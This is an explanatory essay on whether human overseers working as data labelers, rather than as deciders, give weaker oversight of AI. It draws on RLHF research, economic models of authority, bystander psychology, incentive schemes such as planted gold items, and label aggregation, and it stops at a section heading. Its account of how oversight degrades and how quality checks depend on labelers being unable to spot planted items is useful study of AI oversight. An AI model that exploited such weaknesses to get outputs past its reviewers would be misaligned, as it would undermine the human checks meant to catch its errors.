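# Does treating human overseers as data sources rather than deciders weaken AI oversight?

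## Deciders and labelers in AI oversight

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system does to catch its mistakes. These people serve as deciders, data sources, or occasionally both. A *decider* makes the judgment that determines what happens in the case at hand. A *data source* provides judgments that are used to train or evaluate a system but don't settle any case by themselves. A *labeler* is a data source hired by a company to mark, rank or score what AI systems produce. The question is whether people judge worse as labelers than they would as deciders because the role, or merely the belief that they hold it, lowers their effort, vigilance or honesty.

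Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to clean a badly stained bathroom, and the chatbot drafts a reply that recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia cleaner, which gives off a toxic gas. Two people see the draft.

One is a decider at the company that runs the chatbot. The software holds the reply until she presses a button. She blocks it, and the user gets a short apology instead. Had she approved it, the bad advice would have gone out a second later, with no further step in between. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a check at this point can matter more than any other, because the operator can still step in before the output takes effect. Hardly any chatbot has a person reading every reply, and the EDPS's own examples are mammography, police custody and airliners, but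 using a chatbot makes the comparison easier.

The other person is a labeler, who sees the same draft on another day in a queue of several hundred items. His screen shows the user's question and two replies. Reply A warns against mixing the cleaners, and reply B, the draft, recommends it. He picks A. The software records the question, both replies and his preference in a database, then shows him the next item. His choice doesn't help the user who wanted a clean bathroom. The chatbot may have sent reply B to a user last week, or it may have generated the reply only for the labeling queue.

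### How a label takes effect

Researchers were already collecting data from people they called overseers before ChatGPT. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors watch pairs of very short clips of simulated robots and Atari games and pick the clip that showed the better behavior. They call the person who picks a "human overseer" and describe how that person's judgments enter a database.

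"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training takes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers use human judgments to train a *reward model* that scores AI outputs, and its scores guide the rest of the training. In the paper's experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the AI agents did.

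A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the labeler's choice to a score. Write r(A) for the score that the reward model gives to reply A, and r(B) for the score it gives to reply B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(A)-r(B))))

Suppose that partway through training, the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives A a probability of 1/(1+exp(-1)), or about 0.73, of being chosen. If the labeler chooses A, training widens the gap a little to make that choice more probable. The adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave the other choice, which is 0.27. If the labeler had clicked B by mistake, training would have narrowed the gap, with an adjustment proportional to 0.73. When the model already ranks a pair correctly, a mistaken click therefore has a larger effect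 than a correct one, nearly three times as large in this example, though thousands of other comparisons affect the same scores and can correct the error. To account for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues use a version of the formula that assumes people answer at random 10% of the time.

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 give the same 0.73, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. This matters a good deal for safety because a comparison never records that a reply is unsafe. If both replies had recommended the mixture and one had added a line about opening a window, the labeler would have picked that one, and its score would have risen relative to the other's. The "chosen" answer is the better of the replies shown and, as Lambert notes, is often not correct.

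Labels can also fail to record how serious a fault is. Some early projects let labelers mark how strongly they preferred one reply on an eight-point scale, but Lambert reports that the developers still reduced the marks to A or B before training. A reply preferred because the other could put someone in hospital then gets the same label as one preferred because it reads slightly better. The choice of pairs also limits what anyone can learn from them. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, a set in which every rejected reply is obviously bad may teach crude refusal and little about subtle untruths.

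The best public account of the scale of human labeling is still *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine replies, and a ranking of nine gave 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model to score replies. The chatbot then wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored them, and training pushed the chatbot toward replies that scored well. A labeler's choices therefore affect users only indirectly, through the reward model and the chatbot trained on its scores.

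Some labels are never used. Lambert describes contracts in which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches for poor quality. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of data probably never reaches a finished model. *Influence*, the probability that one person's judgment changes the outcome, is therefore close to one for the decider and tiny for any single label, sometimes zero. But the decider controls only one reply to one user, while 40 labelers together shaped the replies of a system with a great many users.

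Labelers also supply measurements. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers compare the largest InstructGPT model with its predecessor, GPT-3, and the labelers preferred InstructGPT's output about 85% of the time. A figure like that can help a company decide what to release, so labelers may inform a decision that someone else makes. People still do this work, even though feedback from an AI model now costs less than a cent an item. Lambert writes that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's system card for its 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8 lists preference selection and safety evaluation among the tasks the company gives to workers from data platforms.

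### What else changes with the role

Suppose the labeler had picked reply B and the decider would have blocked it. When a decider becomes a labeler, five things usually change together, and any of them could explain the difference, so the role itself may not be the cause.

*Authority* is the actual power to approve, change or stop an outcome. A title is a poor guide to who has it. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group whose members looked like overseers, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

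*Role framing* is what people are told about the purpose of their judgment, and it can change without changing their authority. An employer could truthfully tell the labeler that his ratings keep families safe, or that each rating is one of thousands of inputs to a statistical model. In the 2017 experiments, the contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and knew nothing about the algorithm behind it.

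*Accountability* is the expectation of having to justify one's judgment to someone. If the user ends up in hospital, a manager will ask why the decider pressed "approve", but nobody is likely to trace the accident to a labeler's row in a database. Accountability does not necessarily make people intervene more, however. The EDPS observes that operators may leave a system's output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later turns out to be right.

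Deciders and labelers also have different information about the case. The decider may see the user's earlier messages, and she knows that the reply is about to go to a real person. The labeler often has little more than the text. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their labelers to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the outputs. Their example is toxic text, which does harm in a live chatbot but could help someone build a toxicity filter. Even a careful labeler may misjudge such a case without knowing how the text will be used.

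Finally, deciders are more likely than labelers to draw a salary that does not depend on how many items they handle. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, which at the US minimum wage came to some $36, or less than a cent per label. Lambert puts the 2026 cost of a single human preference at around $1 or more, and in some cases over $10 per prompt. That is the buyer's cost, which does not show how much the labeler receives.

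A study that compares salaried moderators with online contractors varies authority, time per item and knowledge of the user all at once. If the contractors miss more, the reason could be that people without authority stop caring, but it could equally be that they had four seconds per item and didn't know who the user was. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change one factor and hold the rest constant, and few have done so with people who oversee AI. Most of the evidence comes from neighboring fields, so it matters exactly what the researchers varied in each study.

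### Effort, vigilance and honesty

It matters just as much what they measured, since "worse oversight" can mean at least three things.

*Effort* is the time and care that a person puts into a judgment. Researchers usually measure it by time per item and by accuracy on *gold items*, which are test items with known answers mixed into the ordinary work. Neither measure is very useful alone. In the 2017 experiments, the clips lasted one or two seconds, so the contractors were not necessarily hasty when they took three to five seconds per comparison.

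Agreement between labelers is a risky substitute for accuracy because careful and careless labelers can agree equally often. Ouyang and colleagues found that any two of their labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. Careful people with somewhat different tastes could produce that rate, but so could people with identical tastes who click at random on a third of the items. (Two such people would both be paying attention about 45% of the time and would agree by luck on half of the rest.) The agreement rate may not track selection for skill either. A separate set of labelers, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77.3%.

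*Vigilance* is a sustained readiness to notice rare faults. It is measured by the share of those faults a person detects, preferably tracked hour by hour and alongside a count of false alarms. Average accuracy barely reflects vigilance. If 5 replies in 1,000 are dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time but catches none of the dangerous ones. Automation complacency, the habit of checking a system less because it usually works, also reduces vigilance.

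*Honesty* here means reporting what one actually judges, without guessing, copying or strategic distortion. A labeler who overlooks the toxic gas and picks reply B is wrong but honest. A labeler who spots the gas but picks B to keep his agreement score up, because he suspects most of his colleagues will prefer its friendlier tone, files a false report despite his effort and vigilance. Measuring honesty means comparing reports with beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. Ouyang and colleagues couldn't infer their models' beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead. With people, researchers can at least control what a person has seen, or ask again in private when the answer has no consequences. The rating form can also prevent honest answers. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them, but a scale with an even number of points,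 like the eight-point one, has no option for a tie, so a labeler who sees no difference has to make one up.

### Where the overseer stands

Real arrangements don't divide neatly into deciders and labelers. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (2026), the legal scholar Jake Goldenfein argues that laws requiring human oversight of AI and automated decision-making (ADM) use one name for three different roles: "final decision-maker", "system operator" and "supply chain input". The final decision-maker is the decider of the bathroom example. A system operator, on a natural reading, watches over a running system and can step in, but most cases go through without any human judgment. The labeler fits best as a supply chain input, because an organization buys human judgment from a vendor, much as it buys computing time, and builds it into the product. Goldenfein distinguishes the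 forms by the overseer's relationship to the organization that controls the automation, by who is accountable, and by the labor arrangements.

He complains that researchers treat human oversight as a single thing and then try to generalize from highly stylized experiments. That seems fair, and it is a problem for every side of the argument about labelers. A laboratory study of people who make final decisions may reveal little about operators who monitor systems that rarely need intervention, and even less about contractors who rank chatbot replies at home.

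There are three main views on how the labeler's role affects oversight. The first is that it weakens oversight, because people who know their judgment won't decide the outcome will put less effort into it and feel freer to slant it. The second is that labeling is no weaker than deciding and can be stronger, because labelers aren't under pressure to approve an urgent case and other people can check and pool their answers. The third is that the role matters less than working conditions, so a labeler with enough time, information and pay will do better than a decider with too little of them.

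## The view that a labeler's role weakens oversight

Checking whether a chatbot's reply is safe takes work, and people have more reason to do it if their conclusion will decide what happens. Economists made this argument about companies long before people began ranking chatbot replies, and psychologists reached a similar idea through experiments on groups. If either is right, a labeler would probably check less carefully than a decider.

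### The right to decide

The economic argument goes back to Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who hasn't looked into a proposal will usually approve it, because overruling a better-informed subordinate risks picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without having formal authority.

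In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical until someone investigates, and some are bad enough that neither wants to choose without investigating. The subordinate chooses an effort e, which he finds burdensome, and with probability e he learns what every project would yield. The boss also investigates and succeeds with probability E. The subordinate gets a benefit b from his own favorite project and a fraction β of b from the boss's favorite.

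If the boss has the right to decide, the subordinate's findings matter only when the boss has learned nothing. This happens with probability 1 − E, so a little more effort is worth (1 − E)b to him. If he has the right to decide, he gets b whenever he investigates successfully. When he fails, he may still get βb, because the boss may have found her own favorite and suggested it. A little more effort is then worth (1 − βE)b, which is never less than (1 − E)b. With E = 0.5, β = 0.6 and b = 1, the value of extra effort rises from 0.5 to 0.7. He works harder because the boss can no longer discard what he finds, but the drawback for her is that he picks the project he likes best. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening later tested the link between authority and effort in a laboratory experiment.

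If β is 1, the two expressions are equal, and the right to decide adds nothing. In this model, authority motivates people only to the extent that they expect a boss to choose something they like less. This makes the argument weaker when applied to safety checks, since a reviewer and her employer both want to stop a reply that would lead a user to inhale toxic gas. The argument is more persuasive when they disagree, for example about whether a profitable feature is too risky.

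Giving a subordinate authority can even reduce his effort. A referee suggested a case to Aghion and Tirole in which the subordinate already knows of an option that suits him fairly well but harms the boss. Once he has the right to decide, he can choose that option without investigating. Aghion and Tirole answer that the boss would rule the option out in advance or keep a veto over it. But a reviewer of chatbot replies always has such an option, which is to approve a reply without checking it, and a company can't rule out approval when most replies deserve it.

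### When an AI can make the decision

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, replace the boss's investigation with an AI's. Their model has a principal (such as a company), a human agent and an AI. With probability E, the AI learns what every project would yield, at no extra cost, and picks the one the company likes best. With probability e, the human learns the same, at a cost, but prefers a project that is worth only a fraction α as much to the company as its favorite.

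The company first gives either the AI or the human the right to decide. The human then chooses how hard to work. The one without the right to decide reports its findings, and the other picks a project. If neither has found anything, no project goes ahead.

As in the older model, the value of the human's effort is (1 − E)b when the AI decides and (1 − βE)b when the human does. Athey and colleagues describe a human under AI authority as tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel" because the AI makes so many of the choices. The company therefore has to weigh the benefit of an AI whose goals match its own against the extra effort a human makes when in charge.

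As a made-up example, let b = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, let the disutility of effort e be e²/2, and let the company's favorite project be worth 1 to the company.

| How often the AI finds the best project | Human's effort if the human decides | Company's payoff | Human's effort if the AI decides | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.800 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.50 | 0.700 |
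| 90% | 0.55 | 0.845 | 0.10 | 0.908 |

An AI that succeeds half the time leaves the company worse off than having no AI, even though it costs nothing to run, because the human relies on it and tries less hard, which loses the company more than the AI adds. When the AI succeeds 90% of the time, the company does best to let it decide, and the human makes little effort.

This is why a company may prefer a less reliable AI than it could build. Athey and colleagues call such a system "unreliable AI" when it has the right to decide. When the human has that right, the company may even want an "antagonistic AI", biased toward projects the human dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid relying on its suggestions. In other conditions a better AI always helps, either by replacing the human or by assisting one whose effort barely changes as the AI improves.

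There is some evidence that people slacken in this way. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people reduced their effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Their remedy is to automate the cases in which the AI is confident and give people the uncertain ones.

In the basic model, however, the AI either finds the best project or suggests nothing, so the human only has to fill in missing answers. People overseeing real AI systems also have to catch wrong answers, such as a chatbot's recommendation to mix bleach with ammonia, which come with no signal that the AI has failed. The model's human without authority also still decides every case in which the AI suggests nothing, whereas a labeler decides none. Going by the model, labelers should try less than deciders, but we can't use it to estimate how much less.

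### Influence and effort

An invented example makes the step from authority to influence. A reviewer looks at a reply that contains a fault and catches it with probability e, which is also her effort. Effort costs her c·e²/2, so each further bit of care costs more than the last. She values a catch that changes the outcome at b, and her influence is the probability q. She therefore chooses e to maximize

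q·b·e − c·e²/2

A little more effort gains her q·b and costs her c·e. She stops where the two are equal, which gives

e = q·b/c

Suppose b/c is 0.8. A sole decider has an influence of 1, so she chooses an effort of 0.8 and catches four out of five faults.

If she is instead one of five reviewers who decide by majority vote, her vote matters only if the other four split two against two. If each of them is right 80% of the time, the probability of a split is 6 × 0.64 × 0.04 = 0.154, where 6 is the number of ways to pick the two who are right. Her effort drops to 0.8 × 0.154, or about 0.12, and she catches one fault in eight.

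That calculation assumes the other four keep working. If they reason as she does, they also drop to 0.12, a two-two split becomes rarer still (about 7%), and everyone's best effort falls below 0.06. The same reasoning then applies again. With these numbers, the only level of effort that all five would stick to is zero. (Pooling judgments has benefits of its own, but they depend on people making some effort.)

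A single label usually has far less influence than one vote in five. If q were one in a thousand, the formula would give an effort of 0.0008, which is practically random clicking. Real labelers do much better. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT agreed with one another far more often than they would have by chance. Something besides influence motivated them, perhaps pay, habit, conscience or fear of losing the job.

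The example also holds b fixed, which is questionable. If a label changes a chatbot's behavior, it does so for a great many users. A labeler who cared equally about each of them would value that change far more than a decider values blocking one reply, so q·b might not fall at all. The argument therefore works only if people respond to their small chance of making a difference and not to how large that difference might be.

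### Feeling responsible

The psychological argument relies on *diffusion of responsibility*, people's tendency to feel less responsible when others could act too, and on the *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. It doesn't require anyone to make a deliberate calculation.

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility. Students sat alone in small rooms and discussed personal problems over an intercom. One of the other voices, a recording, began to stammer, asked for help and appeared to have a seizure. Darley and Latané varied how many other people the student believed were listening. Of the students who thought only they could hear the seizure, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 62% of those who believed there was one other listener and 31% of those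 who believed there were four. The students who stayed put were still concerned, and many had trembling hands when the experimenter came in.

The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), and Darley and Latané varied the number of bystanders, while every student had full power to get help. The victim was also more likely to get help than the individual figures suggest. If five people each have a 31% chance of acting, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, nearly the same as with a single bystander. Help came later, though, and the calculation applies only because one helper is enough, whereas a majority vote of five needs three alert reviewers.

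Effort also drops when people merely believe that others are contributing, an effect called *social loafing*. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, had students shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of a shouting crowd. On some trials, students shouted alone but believed others were shouting with them. They shouted 82% as intensely as usual when they believed one other person was shouting, and 74% when they believed five were.

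Latané and colleagues suggest an explanation for loafing that resembles the influence formula. If a group of n people shares the credit for its total output, each member gets back only 1/n of what he adds, so his incentive should shrink in proportion. With six people, the incentive should fall to about 17% of the original, yet the students still shouted at 74%. People do loaf in groups, but their effort falls much less than their incentive.

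Latané and colleagues also report an earlier experiment, by Petty and others, that is closer to labeling than shouting is. People evaluating poems and editorials reported putting in less mental effort as part of an anonymous group than when they alone were responsible. The experiment varied responsibility and anonymity together, so their effects can't be separated, and it relied on people's own reports of their effort. Labelers may not be anonymous, since labeling software can record who chose what. Latané and colleagues reason that people would stop loafing in groups if others could identify their contributions and reward them accordingly.

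The presence of others also changes how people experience their own actions. In *Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018), volunteers could press a button to stop a balloon from inflating before it burst. They lost a few points if they stopped it and many if it burst. In half the trials, another player could stop the balloon instead. The researchers looked only at trials in which the volunteer had pressed the button, so actual control was the same with and without the other player. Volunteers still rated their control over the result about half a point lower, on an eight-point scale, when the other player could have acted.

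*Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier experiment with a similar task, which also found a weaker brain response to the outcomes. The researchers interpret this as people paying less attention to the results of their actions. If that carries over to labeling, labelers who know that thousands of others are labeling may learn less from their mistakes. But neither experiment measured how carefully people made judgments, and the difference in ratings was modest.

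The largest effect comes from a much harsher setting. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested women in groups of three, who took turns as "commander", "agent" and "victim". The agent could give the victim a painful electric shock and earn five cents for it. Agents rated their responsibility at 89% on average when they chose freely and 41% when the commander told them what to do. But the experiment varied who made the choice, so it is a poor comparison for labelers, who choose freely which reply they prefer. Labelers also lose sight of the consequences of their choices, which the agents saw across the table even when under orders.

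Limiting what overseers can do may also weaken their moral responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) discusses people who oversee drones and argues that an overseer is morally responsible for a crash only if she understands why it happened and helped to cause it. Restricting her options can make flying safer, but it weakens her causal link to a crash and may make her a scapegoat. A labeler's causal link to any particular harm is weaker still. Whether people who are less responsible in this sense also check less carefully is a separate question that experiments would have to answer.

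### Paying for accuracy instead

An obvious reply is that labelers work for money. Suppose the company pays a bonus w for each fault that a reviewer catches, whether or not her judgment changes the outcome. Her best effort becomes

e = (q·b + w)/c

If c = 1 and b = 0.8, the voter with an influence of 0.154 needs a bonus of about 0.68 to work as hard as the sole decider, and a labeler with no influence needs 0.8. In this example, a bonus can fully make up for a lack of influence, provided the company can tell when someone has caught a fault.

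Faults are often rare, however, which makes accurate labeling expensive. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study labelers who receive a suggested answer from an AI and can submit it unchanged. If the AI is wrong with probability p, a labeler who always copies it is still right on all but a fraction p of the items. With the same kind of effort cost as in the example above and c = 1, inducing an effort of 0.5 requires a payment of 5 per correct label when the AI errs once in ten items, and 500 when it errs once in a thousand. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on observed accuracy, payments must keep rising as the AI's errors become rarer.

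They build on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, summarized in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Bastani and Cachon conclude that companies may rationally delay adopting better AI, do without human checks, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey and colleagues reached the last of these conclusions by analyzing authority, while Bastani and Cachon derive it from the cost of paying people.

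Rare faults are as much a problem for deciders as for labelers. If 5 replies in 1,000 are dangerous, a sole decider who must choose her effort before knowing which ones they are has an incentive of only 0.005 × b per reply. Her effort falls from 0.8 to 0.004, even though she has complete authority. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a related failure in which people who keep the final decision may accept an AI's advice even when they would be more accurate on their own, because the improvement isn't worth the effort of working out the answer. The paper proposes a bonus for deciding independently, so in this case deciders also need a financial incentive.

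Yin and colleagues' solution is for the company to deliberately show a wrong AI answer on a small share of items, called gold items, and pay a bonus to anyone who corrects it. In the simple version of their model, effort equals the share of planted items times the bonus. Planting errors in 5% of items with a bonus of 10 gives an effort of 0.5 at an average cost of 0.25 per item, however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own. A labeler under this scheme could easily check more carefully than a decider without it. The scheme depends on labelers being unable to tell the planted items from the rest.

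Paying for accuracy also depends on known answers, and this is its weakest point. A company can plant the bleach reply because everyone who knows chemistry agrees about it, but it can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has recognized yet. The bonus gives labelers good reason to look for familiar faults, but no reason to think hard about an unfamiliar item that obviously isn't a test. If experts disagree about whether a reply on abortion is fair, the company has no correct answer to pay for, and paying labelers to agree with one another rewards them for guessing the popular view.

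Aghion and Tirole make a similar distinction. When both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, closer checking makes people behave better. When the task is to find out what the right choice is, a boss who investigates and overrules more gives her subordinate less reason to investigate. They cite the business historian Alfred Chandler's account of General Electric in the 1980s. Head office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses but involved itself closely in aerospace and medical equipment, whose novelty made bonuses harder to design. This closer involvement from the top is not the same as giving the people below more authority.

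Offering labelers more pay therefore doesn't resolve the worry about them in novel and disputed cases. A decider who cares what happens to the user has a reason to check a reply carefully, if faults are common enough to be worth looking for. A labeler judging the same reply has almost no influence over what happens and gets no bonus for being right, so his care depends mostly on conscience and habit.

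## The view that labeling roles are no weaker and can be stronger

Even if each labeler tries less hard than a decider would, an organization may still get better judgments from labelers, because it can arrange their work in ways that are difficult for live cases. A labeler can judge without knowing what the AI concluded, has no queue of waiting users, and takes no blame for delay. The organization can also give the same item to five people and compare their answers. People without authority aren't always indifferent, either. Some have given up money to train an AI to be fair.

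People who take this view want labelers to do the measuring and someone else to make the decisions.

### Judging without the AI's answer

In the bathroom example, the decider knew which reply the chatbot was about to send, and the labeler didn't. Not knowing may be an advantage, because people tend to adopt an AI's answer once they have seen it.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers label quotes from community conversations by theme, with five workers per quote. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others worked blind. The blind workers' majority choices matched 40% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 81% to 87% for workers who saw the suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them. The workers who saw suggestions spent no less time per item than the blind group, failed simple test questions no more often, and felt more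 confident.

The researchers then graded GPT-4 against each set of human labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.47 against the blind labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The model's answers were the same both times, but a company using the assisted labels would have concluded that its model was much better. The themes were open to interpretation, so the blind labels weren't necessarily right, but they were independent of the model under test.

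Schroeder and colleagues varied the suggestions, but everyone in their experiment was a labeler. The result therefore favors blind judgment over assisted judgment. It favors labeling over deciding only where labelers work blind and deciders don't. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) points to the same danger on questions with known answers. Seeing an AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on items the AI had got right. On items it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5 points, which could easily have been chance.

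Blame may also distort a decider's judgment. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges cover, so a mistake would harm them less. The judges had full authority throughout, and only the recommendation varied, so the role of blame is an inference. If it's correct, a labeler who has nothing to fear from either answer may report more frankly how the case looks to them.

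However, labelers do react to consequences they imagine. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Balagopalan and others that varied the question people were asked about the same items. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. This suggests that an organization wanting a measurement should ask labelers whether a reply recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, and let someone else decide whether to punish or block it.

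### Pooling the answers

Suppose five labelers each judge correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are. There are ten ways to pick the three who are right, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five, so the probability is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

A single, more careful decider who is right 90% of the time does worse than the majority vote of these five people. But if working as a labeler lowers each person's accuracy from 80% to 70%, the majority is right only 83.7% of the time, and the decider does better. The two are equally accurate when each labeler is right just over 75% of the time.

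| Accuracy of each labeler | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 75% | 89.6% | 95.1% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

The dispute is then about how much care labelers lose. A small loss hardly matters if the organization can add labelers. Nine people at 70% accuracy roughly match the decider, though this requires nine judgments instead of one. Deciders can vote too, as panels of judges do, but it's hard to assemble nine people while a user waits for an answer. The calculation also assumes that voting doesn't change each person's accuracy, but the five voters in the earlier example took less care because they were voting.

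The bottom row is the worrying one for safety. Pooling improves accuracy when each person is usually right but reduces it when each is usually wrong. Average accuracy can hide this problem. Labelers who are right about 80% of all replies may notice a subtle chemical hazard only 40% of the time, and a majority of five would then catch it 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single labeler.

### When labelers share a mistake

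The other assumption is that labelers judge independently, but in practice they often don't. They read the same instructions and may share the same gaps in knowledge.

Suppose each of the five labelers is still right 80% of the time, but one item in ten contains a trap that fools all of them. On the other items they err independently, and each is right 8 times in 9, which keeps their overall accuracy at 80%. The majority is right on 98.8% of the ordinary items and none of the traps, or 89.0% overall, slightly worse than the careful decider. Adding more labelers can never raise this above 90%, because they all fall for the same traps.

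Statisticians express the loss as a number of effective votes. If k people's errors have an average correlation of φ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, their votes are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. In the example φ is 0.44, so the five labelers are worth 1.8. The formula is the one used by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, to study nine AI models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made nine votes worth about 2.2. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% by majority vote. The actual panel reached 72.0%, and its best single member 71.8%.

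Human labelers seem to do better than this. On Kohli's three datasets, the human annotators' votes were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, and the AI panel's between 2.2 and 2.5. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make would have counted as correct. We can't tell from the comparison how often that happened.

Giving all the labelers the same AI suggestions reduces this advantage. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, full agreement among the five workers rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance. A manager who treats agreement as a sign of quality would see that rise as an improvement.

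Sometimes a question has no single right answer. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a labeler who belongs to the group a text insults may understand it better than the other labelers, but majority voting discards her answer as noise. Recruiting a more varied pool only partly helps if the majority keeps outvoting the same people.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

Gold items test labelers only on known faults. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate labelers' reliability from the ordinary items. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts that Dawid and Skene wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers.

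Their model treats the correct answer to each item as unknown and gives each labeler a table of error rates, called a *confusion matrix*. For a safety task, the table contains the probabilities that she calls a dangerous reply dangerous and that she calls a harmless one dangerous. A common way to fit the model is to use the majority's answers as a provisional answer key, score each labeler against it, work out a new key that gives the more reliable labelers more weight, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

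It may seem odd that this can work without an answer key, but patterns of agreement contain a lot of information. Take three labelers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, who mark replies as safe or unsafe. To keep it simple, assume that each is equally likely to err on either kind of reply. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q, their rate of agreement a satisfies

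2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of items, Ana and Cleo on 58%, and Ben and Cleo on 56%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64, where p is Ana's accuracy, so she is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Cleo. If Ana marks a reply unsafe and the other two mark it safe, the model gives odds of 3 to 2 that the reply is unsafe, provided safe and unsafe replies are equally common, whereas a simple majority vote would label it safe.

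The gain over majority voting can be large when labelers miss faults more often than they raise false alarms. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated such labelers, with three assigned to each item. Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, while majority voting recovered 79.4%.

But 0.64 has two square roots, 0.8 and -0.8, so accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce exactly the same rates of agreement as 90%, 80% and 60%. The labels alone can't distinguish three good labelers from three who are usually wrong, so whoever applies the method has to assume that most labelers are right more often than not. If most of them don't know that bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas when mixed, the one who does know will look unreliable on those items, and the method may give her less weight.

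The method also assumes that labelers' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Under this assumption, five matching votes in the example with the traps would be 99.9% certain to be right if both answers were equally likely beforehand, but they would actually be right 83% of the time. Kohli found the same kind of overconfidence in practice. When all nine AI judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right almost always. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost to shared errors.

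Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding judges may not help. In some cases every judge is better than chance, yet a method that assumes the judges are independent keeps making errors at a constant rate however many judges there are. The paper's method, which models how judges' errors correlate, did better on three real datasets. *JABER* (2026) takes a related approach to checking labels, allowing that annotators may agree because they share a bias. Both methods still need some outside evidence about which answers are correct, such as a chemist's opinion on the cleaning advice.

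### Green's case against relying on deciders

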